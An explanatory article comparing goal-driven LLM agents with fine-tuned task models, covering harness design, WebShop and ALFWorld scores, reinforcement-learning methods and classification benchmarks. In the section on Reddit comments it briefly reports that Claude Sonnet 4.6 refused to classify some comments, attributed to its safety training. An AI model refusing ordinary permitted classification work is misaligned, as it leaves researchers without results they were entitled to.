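# Goal-driven LLM agents in place of models fine-tuned for one task: design, cost and reliability

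## What is a goal-driven agent, and which models would it replace?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights (billions of numbers set by training) and its context (all the text it receives when it is used). A goal-driven agent is a large language model run in a loop. It receives a goal in ordinary language and a set of tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search, a database query or a shell command. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops.

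Before agents, developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a general model for each job, such as routing support tickets or picking products from a catalogue. An agent might do the same work without extra training, because a new job would need only a new goal and perhaps new tools. That would appeal to anyone who maintains many separate models, provided the agent does the work well and cheaply enough.

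### Training a model for one task

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights using examples or rewards from a particular task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, called it the most common approach of recent years and said it usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A labelled example pairs an input with the output a person wants for it, such as a customer's complaint with the department that should handle it. For each example, the training algorithm computes the probability the model gives the wanted output and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it.

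A shopping model shows what this takes in practice. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million real products from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping requests. They then had people do the shopping and recorded 1,012 complete purchases as training material. From the recordings they took 1,421 pairs of a request and the search query that a person typed for it, and used them to fine-tune BART, a model that turns one text into another. They took 9,558 recorded clicks as well, and with these they fine-tuned BERT, a model that encodes text, to predict which button a person would press on a given page. Training a model to copy an expert's actions in this way is imitation learning. For the search model, the training minimised the average of

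$$-\log \pi(a \mid u)$$

over the recorded pairs, where *u* is the request, *a* is the query the person typed, and *π* is the probability the model gives to that query. The quantity shrinks as the human query becomes more probable.

In a second version, Yao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for the outcomes of its own attempts. They let the click model shop and adjusted it according to how well each purchase matched the request. Both versions depended heavily on BERT's earlier general language training. When the researchers started the click model from random weights instead, its success rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

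The trained models have fixed inputs and outputs. The search model takes a request and returns a query, ignoring earlier searches and products already visited. The click model takes a page and its list of buttons and returns a probability for each button. With two small additions to the code and no further training, the models performed nearly as well on the real Amazon and eBay sites as in the simulation. Booking a flight, however, would require new recordings and new training.

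Retraining every weight of a very large model is expensive. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. For GPT-3, this reduces the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. The training examples can also be cheap, since they need not come from people. In distillation, a smaller model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses a simple version of distillation as a baseline, in which a general model, GLM 5.3 Flash, labels randomly chosen cases until it has used 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a small model then trains on the labels.

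### Steering a general model through its context

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and put the task into the context. Brown and colleagues defined the terms that researchers still use. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction. One-shot prompting adds one worked example, and few-shot prompting adds more, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, which was as many as GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens could hold. For example, if the context holds an instruction to translate English into French, a few English words with their French translations, and then one more English word, the most probable continuation is the French for that last word, so the model produces it. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns the task from the examples or recognises a task from its training.

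They wanted this to work because fine-tuning needs a new dataset for every task, and a model trained on a narrow set of examples may pick up accidental features of those examples and do badly on anything outside them. But they reported that few-shot results had mostly been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models. They wrote this in 2020, when their model could process a few pages of text at a time.

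Contexts have since grown, and people now put a wider range of material in them. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) list instructions, examples, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and intermediate results as ways to adapt one frozen model to different work. They add that the quality, order and compression of this material then become a main determinant of how the model behaves. Some of the effort that went into collecting training data now goes into preparing the context.

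### One shopping request, step by step

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also used the simulated shop to test an early agent. The agent ran on PaLM-540B, a general model from Google, with its weights frozen and one worked example of a shopping trip in its context. One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50.

The model first output a search command with most of the request's words. The software ran the search and added the results page to the context. The first three results were a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, a variety pack of fruit snacks and a six-pack of plain banana crisps. The model then wrote a short note, which the researchers call a thought: the first product had the wrong flavour, the second wasn't banana chips, and the third was worth checking although its title didn't mention apple cinnamon. A thought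 has no effect on the shop, but it stays in the context, where it can influence later choices.

The model then opened the third product, which came in several flavours, including apple cinnamon, and several sizes, including a pack of 16. In its second thought, the model wrote that the item seemed good to buy, but named the pack of 6 by mistake. It then selected apple cinnamon and the pack of 16 and bought the product, which ended the run with the full score of 1.0. WebShop scores a purchase by the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the product meets, and lowers the score further if it is the wrong kind of product. The same model, prompted to act without writing thoughts, bought the first search result and scored 0.125.

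A step is one model call and the action that follows from it, so this run had seven steps, two of them thoughts. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt. The fine-tuned shopping model also produces trajectories, since it too searches, clicks and buys one page at a time. The difference is that the fine-tuned model learned to shop from about a thousand recorded purchases, whereas the agent relies on general training and a single example.

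ReAct's cycle of thought, action and result became a standard pattern for agents. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made the idea widely known. A user typed in a goal, and the program used a model such as GPT-4 to split it into smaller tasks and work through them.

### Five properties of an Auto-GPT-style agent

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, set such agents against models trained for the same tasks, with GPT-4 coming out ahead of the trained models and weaker general models falling behind them. To say what they were testing, they gave five properties:

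1. The agent receives only high-level goals and instructions at the start of a complex task, and no human guides it from step to step.
2. At every step it writes out its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism before it acts.
3. It can take up various tools from simple instructions and a few examples.
4. It has a long-term memory and a way of retrieving things from it.
5. Fitting it to a new task takes little effort, such as writing a goal and describing the tools.

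In the shopping test, the goal was simply the customer's sentence. Each possible action, such as searching or clicking, became a tool with one to three examples of its use, because instructions without examples had worked poorly. Given a request for a pink two-pack of hair towels under $20, GPT-4 wrote that it had found a match and gave the price of $4.99 as its reason. It then planned to open the item, review it and buy it, and issued the command to click. The format doesn't guarantee much reflection, since at one step in another purchase the model filled the criticism field with "N/A".

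This list is narrower than the definition of an agent as a model in a loop. PaLM's shopping trip would not meet the fourth property, since the model had no memory beyond its context, and it wrote thoughts at only two of its seven steps. The fifth property matters most for replacing trained models, because an agent that needed months of adjustment for each new task would lose its main advantage over fine-tuning, even if it had memory and made plans.

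### The harness

A language model only produces text. Other software has to build its input, run the commands it writes and end the run, and that software is the harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study that runs the same models under different harnesses on medical tasks, define it formally as three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). For a model *m* and a task *x*, the harness starts from an initial state *s*₀. The state contains everything the system is keeping track of: the history so far, any files, the plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as *T*(*s*ₜ) = 0, the harness repeats three operations:

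1. *C* selects from the state the context that the model will receive, so that *c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ).
2. The model produces an action *a*ₜ, drawn from *π*(*a* | *c*ₜ), its probability distribution over responses to that context.
3. *U* takes the state, the action and the task, carries out the action, and returns the result *o*ₜ together with an updated state *s*ₜ₊₁.

*T* determines when the run stops. In the banana chip purchase, *C* assembled the worked example, the request and the pages so far, *U* ran the search and the clicks, and *T* ended the run once the model had bought something.

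Each procedure leaves open some choices that have nothing to do with the model. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), WebShop agents receive a template at every step with the task, the number of steps already taken, a set number of the most recent observations and actions, and the current page. Products the agent saw before then no longer appear in its history. Stopping rules also vary. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) allows an agent 15 turns in WebShop and 50 in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and counts a run as a failure if it needs more. Guo and colleagues divide the harness more finely, into six parts, one of which checks and constrains what the model proposes through tests, permissions and sandboxes. Designers must also decide how much of the order of work the harness fixes in advance and how much the model chooses.

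Wang and colleagues define an agent as the pair (*m*, *h*), where *m* is the model and *h* is the harness it runs in. A scoring rule gives each trajectory a value between 0 and 1. Under this definition of an agent, a statement such as "GPT-4 succeeds on 24% of shopping tasks" is incomplete, because the figure applies to GPT-4 in one particular harness.

### Which comparison bears on replacement

Research papers use the word "agent" for systems that differ in what they show about replacing fine-tuned models, and some results that look relevant involve no agent. The simplest case is a single zero-shot call. In the zero-shot mode of *Agent in a Bottle*, the model receives a description of the task and one case. It has no tools, and its first answer is final. A poor score in this mode shows that the model couldn't answer unaided, but not what it could do with a search engine or a compiler.

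An agent can run on a general model with its weights unchanged or on a model fine-tuned for the task, and both kinds use a harness. *TAPO* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning in WebShop. The trained model succeeded on 77.9% of requests, against 35.9% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much larger general model from 2025 that received only a prompt. Both systems count as agents because they shop by themselves, but as evidence on whether general models can replace fine-tuned ones, the result favours fine-tuning.

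*NKI-Agent* (2026) reports results for these arrangements on one kind of task, writing kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips. Kernels are the low-level programs that do the heavy computation on an AI chip. The general model is Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and the fine-tuned one is a small model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time. The figures are the share of 60 tasks that each arrangement solved.

| Model | Single call | Agent with tools |
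|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, general | 0% | 63.3% |
| Small model, fine-tuned for the task | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Comparing models only on single calls suggests that fine-tuning is indispensable here, but comparing only agents with tools suggests that it isn't. The gain comes more from the tools' feedback than from repetition, since five rounds without tools left the fine-tuned model at 15.0%. Sixty tasks in an unusual programming language can't settle whether fine-tuning is needed in general. Training examples for these chips are also scarce, which puts the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage it wouldn't have in a field with plentiful data.

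The question is whether an agent built on a general model, with no training on the task, could replace a model trained for it. The trained model may answer in one call, as a support-ticket classifier does, or act step by step, like the WebShop shopper. Labels don't reliably show whether a system was trained for the task. *Depth Before Breadth* groups its competitors into closed-source models, prompting agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning, and only the last group was trained on the task. "Specialised" is also ambiguous. *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (2026) uses it for agents that combine domain knowledge with a workflow designed for the job, and a developer can supply both without changing the model's weights.

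General models have changed since 2022. Guo and colleagues describe a trend towards training models in interactive environments to plan, use tools and recover from errors. A model trained this way still counts as general if its practice covered many kinds of work. The distinction between general and fine-tuned models is less clear if that practice included a shop much like the one in the test, and outsiders can seldom inspect a closed model's training data to check.

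## Did the first such agents beat models trained for the task?

In 2023 Yang and colleagues tested Auto-GPT-style agents on online shopping and household chores, two tasks for which trained models already existed. They concluded that the GPT-4 agent had outperformed the trained models. Its lead in shopping was less than one purchase, too small to support that conclusion. Its lead in household chores was large, but the trained model was weak. Since then, reinforcement learning has raised the scores of small trained models far above those of 2023, and general models without such training have come close to them on only one of the two tasks.

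### Two tasks and the models trained for them

The shopping task was WebShop, the simulated store described above. Yang and colleagues used only its first 50 requests because running GPT-4 on more would have cost too much. A purchase counted as a success only if the product, attributes, options and price all matched the request. The trained shopper was the original imitation-learning system, in which BART writes the search query and BERT chooses the clicks. The researchers tested it with product images and also without them, since the language models couldn't see images. They also tested a simple rule that always buys the first search result.

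The household task was the text game ALFWorld. The player reads a list of the furniture in a room and a goal such as "clean some soapbar and put it in countertop", then responds with commands like "go to countertop 1" or "take soapbar 1 from countertop 1". After each command, the game reports what happens. The six types of goal are moving an object, moving two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the usual split as 3,553 games for training, 140 for testing in familiar settings and 134 for testing in unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues used the 134 games in unfamiliar settings.

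The trained player was the text-only part of an agent called BUTLER, which learned through DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a form of imitation learning. Plain imitation learning uses recordings of an expert, which rarely show how to recover from a mistake because the expert rarely makes one. In DAgger, the partly trained model plays, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the model gets into, and the model is trained again with those answers added to its data. When a command failed, the trained player also used beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences, to find an alternative.

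The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and the open model Vicuna. Each had the few examples of tool use mentioned earlier, but no worked example of a complete game or shopping trip. The step limits also favoured the trained models, which had 100 steps against the agents' 20 in WebShop and 50 against 35 in ALFWorld.

### The 2023 scores

The table shows the success rate on both tasks and three other measures for WebShop. The purchase rate is the share of shopping trips that ended in a purchase, and precision is the share of those purchases that fully matched the request. Reward is WebShop's partial-credit score, from 0 to 100, averaged over all trips.

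| System | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | Purchase rate | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent | 0.485 | 0.240 | 0.680 | 0.353 | 46.1 |
| Trained model | 0.306 | 0.227 | 1.000 | 0.227 | 57.7 |
| Claude agent | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.960 | 0.146 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5 agent | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.860 | 0.140 | 43.8 |
| First-result rule | – | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 44.6 |
| Vicuna agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

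On WebShop, GPT-4's success rate of 0.240 means 12 correct purchases out of 50. The trained model's 0.227, averaged over several runs, means about 11.3, so GPT-4 leads by two-thirds of a purchase. It leads by a little over one purchase against the version without images, which had the same information as GPT-4 and scored 0.213. With only 50 requests, the difference between two such success rates has a standard error of about 0.08, roughly six times the 0.013 lead that Yang and colleagues found. They also ran GPT-4 alone only once, so run-to-run noise adds to the uncertainty.

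By then, a better model trained for shopping also existed. *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models* (May 2023) reported that Flan-T5-XL, a Google model fine-tuned on 840 recorded shopping trips, succeeded on 45.0% of 500 test requests. Training on only the 497 recordings with a perfect score gave almost the same result, 44.4%. GPT-4's 24% came from a different set of 50 requests, but it is far below both figures. On this task, the agent matched an older trained model and would probably have done worse than this newer one.

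The ALFWorld result is much firmer. GPT-4 completed 65 of the 134 games and the trained player 41, a difference about three times its standard error, and GPT-4 took fewer steps. The trained player's logs show how it failed many of its games. In one, it had to put a pepper shaker in a drawer, but it repeated "go to cabinet 4" over and over, put a salt shaker in a drawer instead, and then repeated "go to cabinet 2". Its success also varied widely by type of goal. In the original ALFWorld tests, it completed every cooling task but only 24% of the tasks with two objects.

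However, only one of the four general models beat the trained players. Claude completed 11 household games and GPT-3.5 completed 10. Yang and colleagues suspected that these models needed to see whole games. To achieve a goal such as heating a mug, a player must know how heating works in ALFWorld, and examples of single commands don't show the full sequence. Later agents that retrieve demonstrations of similar games do better. Vicuna's scores were zero because it couldn't keep to the output format the harness required, so they don't show whether it could have chosen sensible actions.

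### Why the WebShop measures disagree

GPT-4 scores highest on success and precision, but the trained model leads on reward by more than 11 points. GPT-4's reward is also lower than Claude's and only slightly higher than that of the rule that buys the first result.

The cause is the purchase rate. The trained model always bought something, and a wrong purchase usually earns partial credit. GPT-4 bought something on 34 of its 50 trips, and the other 16 earned nothing, which lowered its average. GPT-4 averaged about 68 points per purchase and the trained model about 58, so GPT-4 chose better products when it bought.

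Yang and colleagues argued that precision may matter more than reward, since a real shopper might prefer no purchase to a wrong one. That is reasonable when the agent buys nothing because nothing fits. But an agent limited to 20 steps can also fail to buy because it runs out of steps, which doesn't help the customer. The right measure also depends on what mistakes cost. If a customer can return a wrong item for free, always buying does little harm, as the trained model does. If returns are expensive, GPT-4's 22 wrong purchases look better than the trained model's 39 or so, although GPT-4 got hardly any more requests right.

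### Adding the trained model's suggestions

Yang and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of system. Their method, Additional Opinions, runs the trained model at every step and places its top action, or its top five, in the agent's context with the instruction "Please use this suggestion as a reference and make your own judgement." The agent still chooses the action, and neither model's weights change. Since the trained model can run beside any language model, this is an easy way to give an agent some of the benefit of task-specific training.

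On WebShop, the suggestions helped all three working agents. GPT-4's success rate rose from 0.240 to 0.300 with one suggestion and 0.320 with five. Five suggestions raised GPT-3.5's rate from 0.120 to 0.230 and Claude's from 0.140 to 0.220. Four extra purchases for GPT-4 are few, but the gains across three models make chance a less likely explanation. The content of the suggestions also mattered, since random ones lowered GPT-3.5's success rate to 0.060, no better than buying the first result.

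The researchers thought that good suggestions narrowed the agent's choices and might offset biases in GPT-4's own judgement. The suggestions seem to have affected the models differently. GPT-4's precision hardly changed (0.353 to 0.372), while its purchase rate rose from 0.680 to 0.860. About four-fifths of its improvement came from completing more purchases. GPT-3.5's precision doubled while its purchase rate fell slightly, so the suggestions helped it choose better products.

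GPT-4's action matched the trained model's single suggestion 55% of the time, so it didn't simply copy the advice. In the hair towel purchase described earlier, the trained model suggested going back to the search page just after GPT-4 had found a matching product. GPT-4 rejected this as unnecessary and opened the product.

In ALFWorld the trained player's advice was much worse, because it often repeated itself. GPT-4 rejected 85% of the suggestions and improved slightly, from 65 completed games to 69. Claude went from 11 to 12. GPT-3.5 rejected 77%, the lowest share of the three, and fell from 10 to 4. In one game, it had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. Without advice, it looked at shelf 2, found neither object and planned to try shelf 3. With advice, it was told "go to shelf 2" while it was already there. It wrote that it should have been more thorough the first time, and went to shelf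 2 again. GPT-3.5 had invented a reason to follow a bad suggestion, which could explain the drop, though six games is a small sample. The method therefore needs either a trained model that is usually right or an agent that can tell when that model is wrong.

### How reinforcement learning changed the trained side

The trained models of 2023 learned mainly by copying. Newer ones start from small general language models and then practise the task many times. A widely used training method is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight, and each attempt receives a reward for its outcome. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse ones less probable. For attempt *τᵢ* with total reward *R*(*τᵢ*), the size and direction of the adjustment depend on its advantage,

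$$A^E(\tau_i) = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}(R)}{F}$$

where the mean covers all attempts in the group and *F* is a scaling factor, usually their standard deviation. Every step in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the agent makes five good clicks and then buys the wrong size, training discourages all six actions equally.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO to judge individual steps. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO finds these repeated situations and compares what happened after the different actions taken there. For each step it first computes the discounted return,

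$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

where *r*ₖ is the reward at step *k*, *T* is the last step and *γ* is a number no greater than 1. With *γ* below 1, an action that leads to success quickly gets a higher return than one that leads to it by a detour. GiGPO then compares this return with the average for all actions taken in the same situation. That gives a step advantage *Aˢ*, and the final value is

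$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

with the weight *ω* set to 1.

Suppose the model opens the second product on a results page in one attempt, finds that it is wrong, returns and successfully buys the first product. In another attempt, it goes from the same results page to the next page and never finds a match. GiGPO ranks opening the first product highest, opening the second lower and going to the next page lowest. This needs no extra practice runs, because GiGPO only regroups steps the model has already taken.

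Feng and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Before training, it succeeded on 14.8% of ALFWorld games and 7.8% of WebShop requests. GRPO raised these figures to 77.6% and 66.1%. GiGPO reached up to 90.8% on ALFWorld and 75.2% on WebShop, depending on the choice of *F*. The general models also tested, which worked from a prompt, did far worse than the trained model. GPT-4o scored 48.0% on ALFWorld and 23.7% on WebShop, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 60.3% and 35.9%.

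Several later methods have improved on GiGPO. *Agent-G²* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts many practice runs partway through an expert's solution, so that a model early in training succeeds often enough to learn. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two actions only if the attempts had made similar progress beforehand. For WebShop, it measures progress with information from the shop's scoring program, which a real shop wouldn't provide. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) gives more weight to actions that the model rates as more plausible once it knows how the attempt ended. All three were used to train Qwen2.5-7B.

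| Training method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, Feng and colleagues | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| Agent-G², Wang, Miao and colleagues | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| MCGPO, Zhang and colleagues | 96.3% | 81.2% |
| RELACE, Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 97.7% | 82.3% |

The order of the last three means little, because Zhang and colleagues' WebShop result varied by about 5 points between training runs, more than the difference between the methods. Results for GiGPO also differ between papers. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and got 67.6% on WebShop, close to the original 67.4%, but Chakrabarti and Indurthi list 73.8% for the same method and model size. The improvement over the 2023 results is far larger than these differences. In *Depth Before Breadth*, even a 1.5-billion-parameter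 model succeeded on 80.2% of WebShop requests.

Better starting models explain part of the progress. When Wang, Miao and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only to copy complete expert solutions, it succeeded on 56.3% of ALFWorld games and 69.5% of WebShop requests. The imitation-learning models in the 2023 experiment had succeeded on 30.6% and 22.7%, respectively. The test conditions differ, but copying an expert evidently works much better with a newer language model.

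### General models on the same tasks since 2025

On ALFWorld, general models have improved nearly as much. Chakrabarti and Indurthi report 86.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol-High, which received no training on the game. That is above GPT-4's 48.5% in 2023, but about 12 points below the 7-billion-parameter model they trained.

A better harness may close most of that gap. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reads records of another model's attempts and rewrites that model's harness over several rounds, without changing its weights. GPT-5.4's score on ALFWorld rose from 76.9% to 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 83.6% to 94.8%. These figures are generous, because a game counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds and each figure comes from the best round. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same games they used to revise the harness, so the result doesn't show how well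 the revised harness would do on new games.

The starting harness also matters a great deal. Qwen3.5-9B began at 53.0% in *HarnessX*. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), the same model solved only 14.9% of the games with a plain ReAct harness, or 24.6% with five attempts. Gemma-4-26B, another general model in that paper, solved 95.8% of the games that involved moving one object and none of those that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or examining one. It could evidently find and carry things, but it probably never worked out the game's special commands, such as "cool potato 2 with fridge 1". Yang and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in GPT-3.5 and Claude.

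Models can also pick up such knowledge as they play. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, had agents write down lessons from their own actions and put the useful ones back into the context. On the 134 unfamiliar games, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from 21.6% to 84.0% and Qwen3.5-35B's from 66.4% to 88.1%. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on examples instead lowered its score to 58.5%, while training it with a form of reinforcement learning during testing gave 73.5%. The agents with notes played the same games five times, and the scores average all five rounds, so some of the gain comes from having seen a game before.

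On WebShop, by contrast, Chakrabarti and Indurthi report a success rate of 25.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol-High, hardly better than GPT-4's 24% in 2023, while their trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 82.3%. With partial credit, GPT-5.6 averaged 28.0 points out of 100. Its successes account for 25.3 of those points, so its failed trips earned fewer than 4 points each on average. Wrong purchases normally earn far more. In the 2023 experiment, the rule that bought the first search result averaged about 41 points on the trips where it failed. GPT-5.6 therefore probably ended most of its failed trips without buying anything, as GPT-4 had sometimes done. The test allowed only 15 steps, so the low success rate doesn't prove that a much stronger general model still can't shop.

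If so, a harness that gets the model to finish its purchases should help. *HarnessX* found that success on 100 WebShop requests rose from 55% to 73% for GPT-5.4 and from 60% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with two attempts per request and with the harness revised on the same requests. A second attempt can at most double a success rate, so Sonnet would succeed at least 38% of the time on a single attempt, and probably much more often. Still, the 7-billion-parameter models trained with Agent-G², MCGPO and RELACE all exceed 80% on one attempt. They had the advantage of training on thousands of attempts in the same simulated shop, with the same scoring rule later used to test them.

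## On which tasks does a trained model still give better answers?

WebShop and ALFWorld require a model to act step by step. Many fine-tuned models do narrower jobs, such as sorting news reports into categories, extracting findings from radiology reports or scoring card payments. On such tasks, trained models mostly outperformed even far larger general models in studies from 2026. General models do better when a label means what its name suggests. When a model can run and correct its code, a general model can far outperform a trained one.

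The studies share a few measures. Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. For a single category, such as kidnappings, precision is the share of the model's kidnapping labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual kidnappings that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. With several categories, micro-F1 pools all the decisions before computing the score, so common categories dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the categories' separate F1 scores, so a category with 20 cases counts as much as one with 2,000.

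### Sorting events and extracting relations

The Global Terrorism Database describes more than 200,000 incidents and assigns each to one or more of nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping or hijacking. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared three fine-tuned models with six general ones on 2,000 incidents from 2017 onwards. The general models received the list of types and a description of the incident, with no worked examples. An answer counted as accurate only if it correctly decided whether each of the nine types applied.

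The weakest fine-tuned model reached 72.9% and the strongest, ConfliBERT, 79.7%. ConfliBERT has only 110 million parameters, but it was trained on a large collection of texts about armed conflict before its fine-tuning. The best commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 65.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 61% and 56%.

Much of the difference comes from one category. On bombings, Gemini's F1 was 0.95, about the same as the fine-tuned models'. On the category "Unknown", it was 0.07, against 0.65 for ConfliBERT, and no commercial model scored above 0.09. People who code incidents have some rule for when a description is too vague to classify, and a model can't infer that rule from the word "Unknown". The fine-tuned models could learn it from thousands of examples.

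Without that category, the ranking changes. Gemini's average F1 over the other eight types works out at about 0.67, below ConfliBERT's 0.72 but above the 0.58 of Confli-mBERT, a general text encoder that Meher fine-tuned on the same database. Training gave Confli-mBERT an advantage mainly on types with many examples, and it did badly on rare ones. Only 613 of the 170,623 incidents in its training data were hijackings, and its F1 on hijackings in the full test set was 0.37.

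Relation extraction identifies the relation, such as place of birth or employer, that a text states between two named things. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and tested it on news, Wikipedia and web text. Its micro-F1 averaged 0.83, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both given a minimal instruction. RoBERTa, an older text encoder, also beat both general models after fine-tuning. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore attribute the advantage to training on the task rather than to any special strength of small language models.

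On literary texts, the tuned models beat GPT-5.4 by about 8 points on a human-labelled benchmark, and by more than 25 points when that benchmark was averaged with a second one. The larger figure deserves less weight because GPT-4o labelled the second benchmark. The score of a model trained on those labels partly reflects how well it reproduces GPT-4o's habits, as well as how well it understands fiction.

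A trained model can outperform a general one with fewer than 1,000 training examples. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) sorted 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims by whether they spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. They repeatedly trained models on four-fifths of the comments, at most 720, and tested on the rest. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the best general model, Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa's lead was greatest on comments that spread the claim. These are often sarcastic or leave the belief unstated, whereas corrections tend to cite evidence or contradict the claim openly.

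The general models' scores also depended heavily on the wording of the labels. On the environmental claim, one score rose from 0.31 with generic labels to 0.54 with labels written for that claim. That change is larger than the gap between Haiku and RoBERTa, so part of the gap may reflect the prompt. Better labels didn't help equally on every claim, though. Using a more capable model didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42 with generic labels. It also refused to classify some comments, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its safety training.

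### Scoring card transactions

Payment companies need a score for each transaction rather than a label, so that they can act on the highest scores. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa, tested how well models detect a rare type of transaction that the company doesn't disclose. A system can always find more of these by flagging more transactions, but it then wrongly flags more ordinary ones. Visa therefore fixes the share of ordinary transactions that are wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate) and measures recall at the threshold that gives this rate, which is the one the business would use. The researchers also report PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, to measure how well a model ranks transactions across all thresholds.

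Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on billions of transactions written out as text. It reached 38.3% recall and a PR-AUC of 35.3%, slightly better than the 37.5% and 35.2% of Visa's production model. General models without any fine-tuning scored 10,000 transactions on a scale of 1 to 1,000, and all of them had zero recall at Visa's false-positive rate.

Although recall was zero, PR-AUC rose with successive generations of general models, and GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessors. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave the transactions Visa was looking for an average score of 0.26 and the others 0.09, so it could partly tell them apart. But it used only 266 different scores for the 10,000 transactions, which left many tied. If Visa allows very few false positives, a few ordinary transactions at the top of the ranking are enough to keep recall at zero.

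The fine-tuned model had also learned things that no general model could know. Each transaction carries an internal Visa product code. When Dou and colleagues changed only this code, replacing one particular code with another, the model's average probability for transactions of the rare type rose from 0.41 to 0.84. It had apparently learned how often each code had occurred with that type in the past, which a general model can't tell from the code alone. But the best general models, like the fine-tuned one, did give larger payments higher scores.

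Access to labelled examples alone didn't produce high recall. Four general models built for tables received 800,000 labelled transactions in their context, without further training, and reached 3.2% to 6.1% recall. XGBoost, a standard method for data in tables, was trained on the same transactions as the fine-tuned Llama and reached only 6.5%. The choice of model and the form of the data evidently mattered as well as the training.

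### Where general models match trained ones

In other tests, the result depends on which general model the researchers choose. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) asked models to identify the topic of Reddit posts from four forums, about anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicide. On the anxiety posts, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.812. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846. The best of the trained models, an encoder called MentalBERT, also scored between the two general models, at 0.831.

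GPT-5.6 Luna lost some points on formatting. For 15.1% of the posts, its answer matched none of the four labels, and Huynh and Pham counted these answers as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 returned a valid label every time. A harness that rejected invalid answers and asked again would probably have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, made the broadest comparison. They took 24 published papers and replaced each paper's own predictor with Jev, a commercial model that receives an input and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev had no training on the tasks. Across 46 test sets, the results split as follows:

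- On 12, Jev beat the paper's method or came within half a point of it.
- On 17, it fell short of that method but did at least about as well as the general model the paper had prompted for comparison. Where a paper had no such comparison, Jev had to reach 80% of the method's score.
- On 17, it did worse than that.

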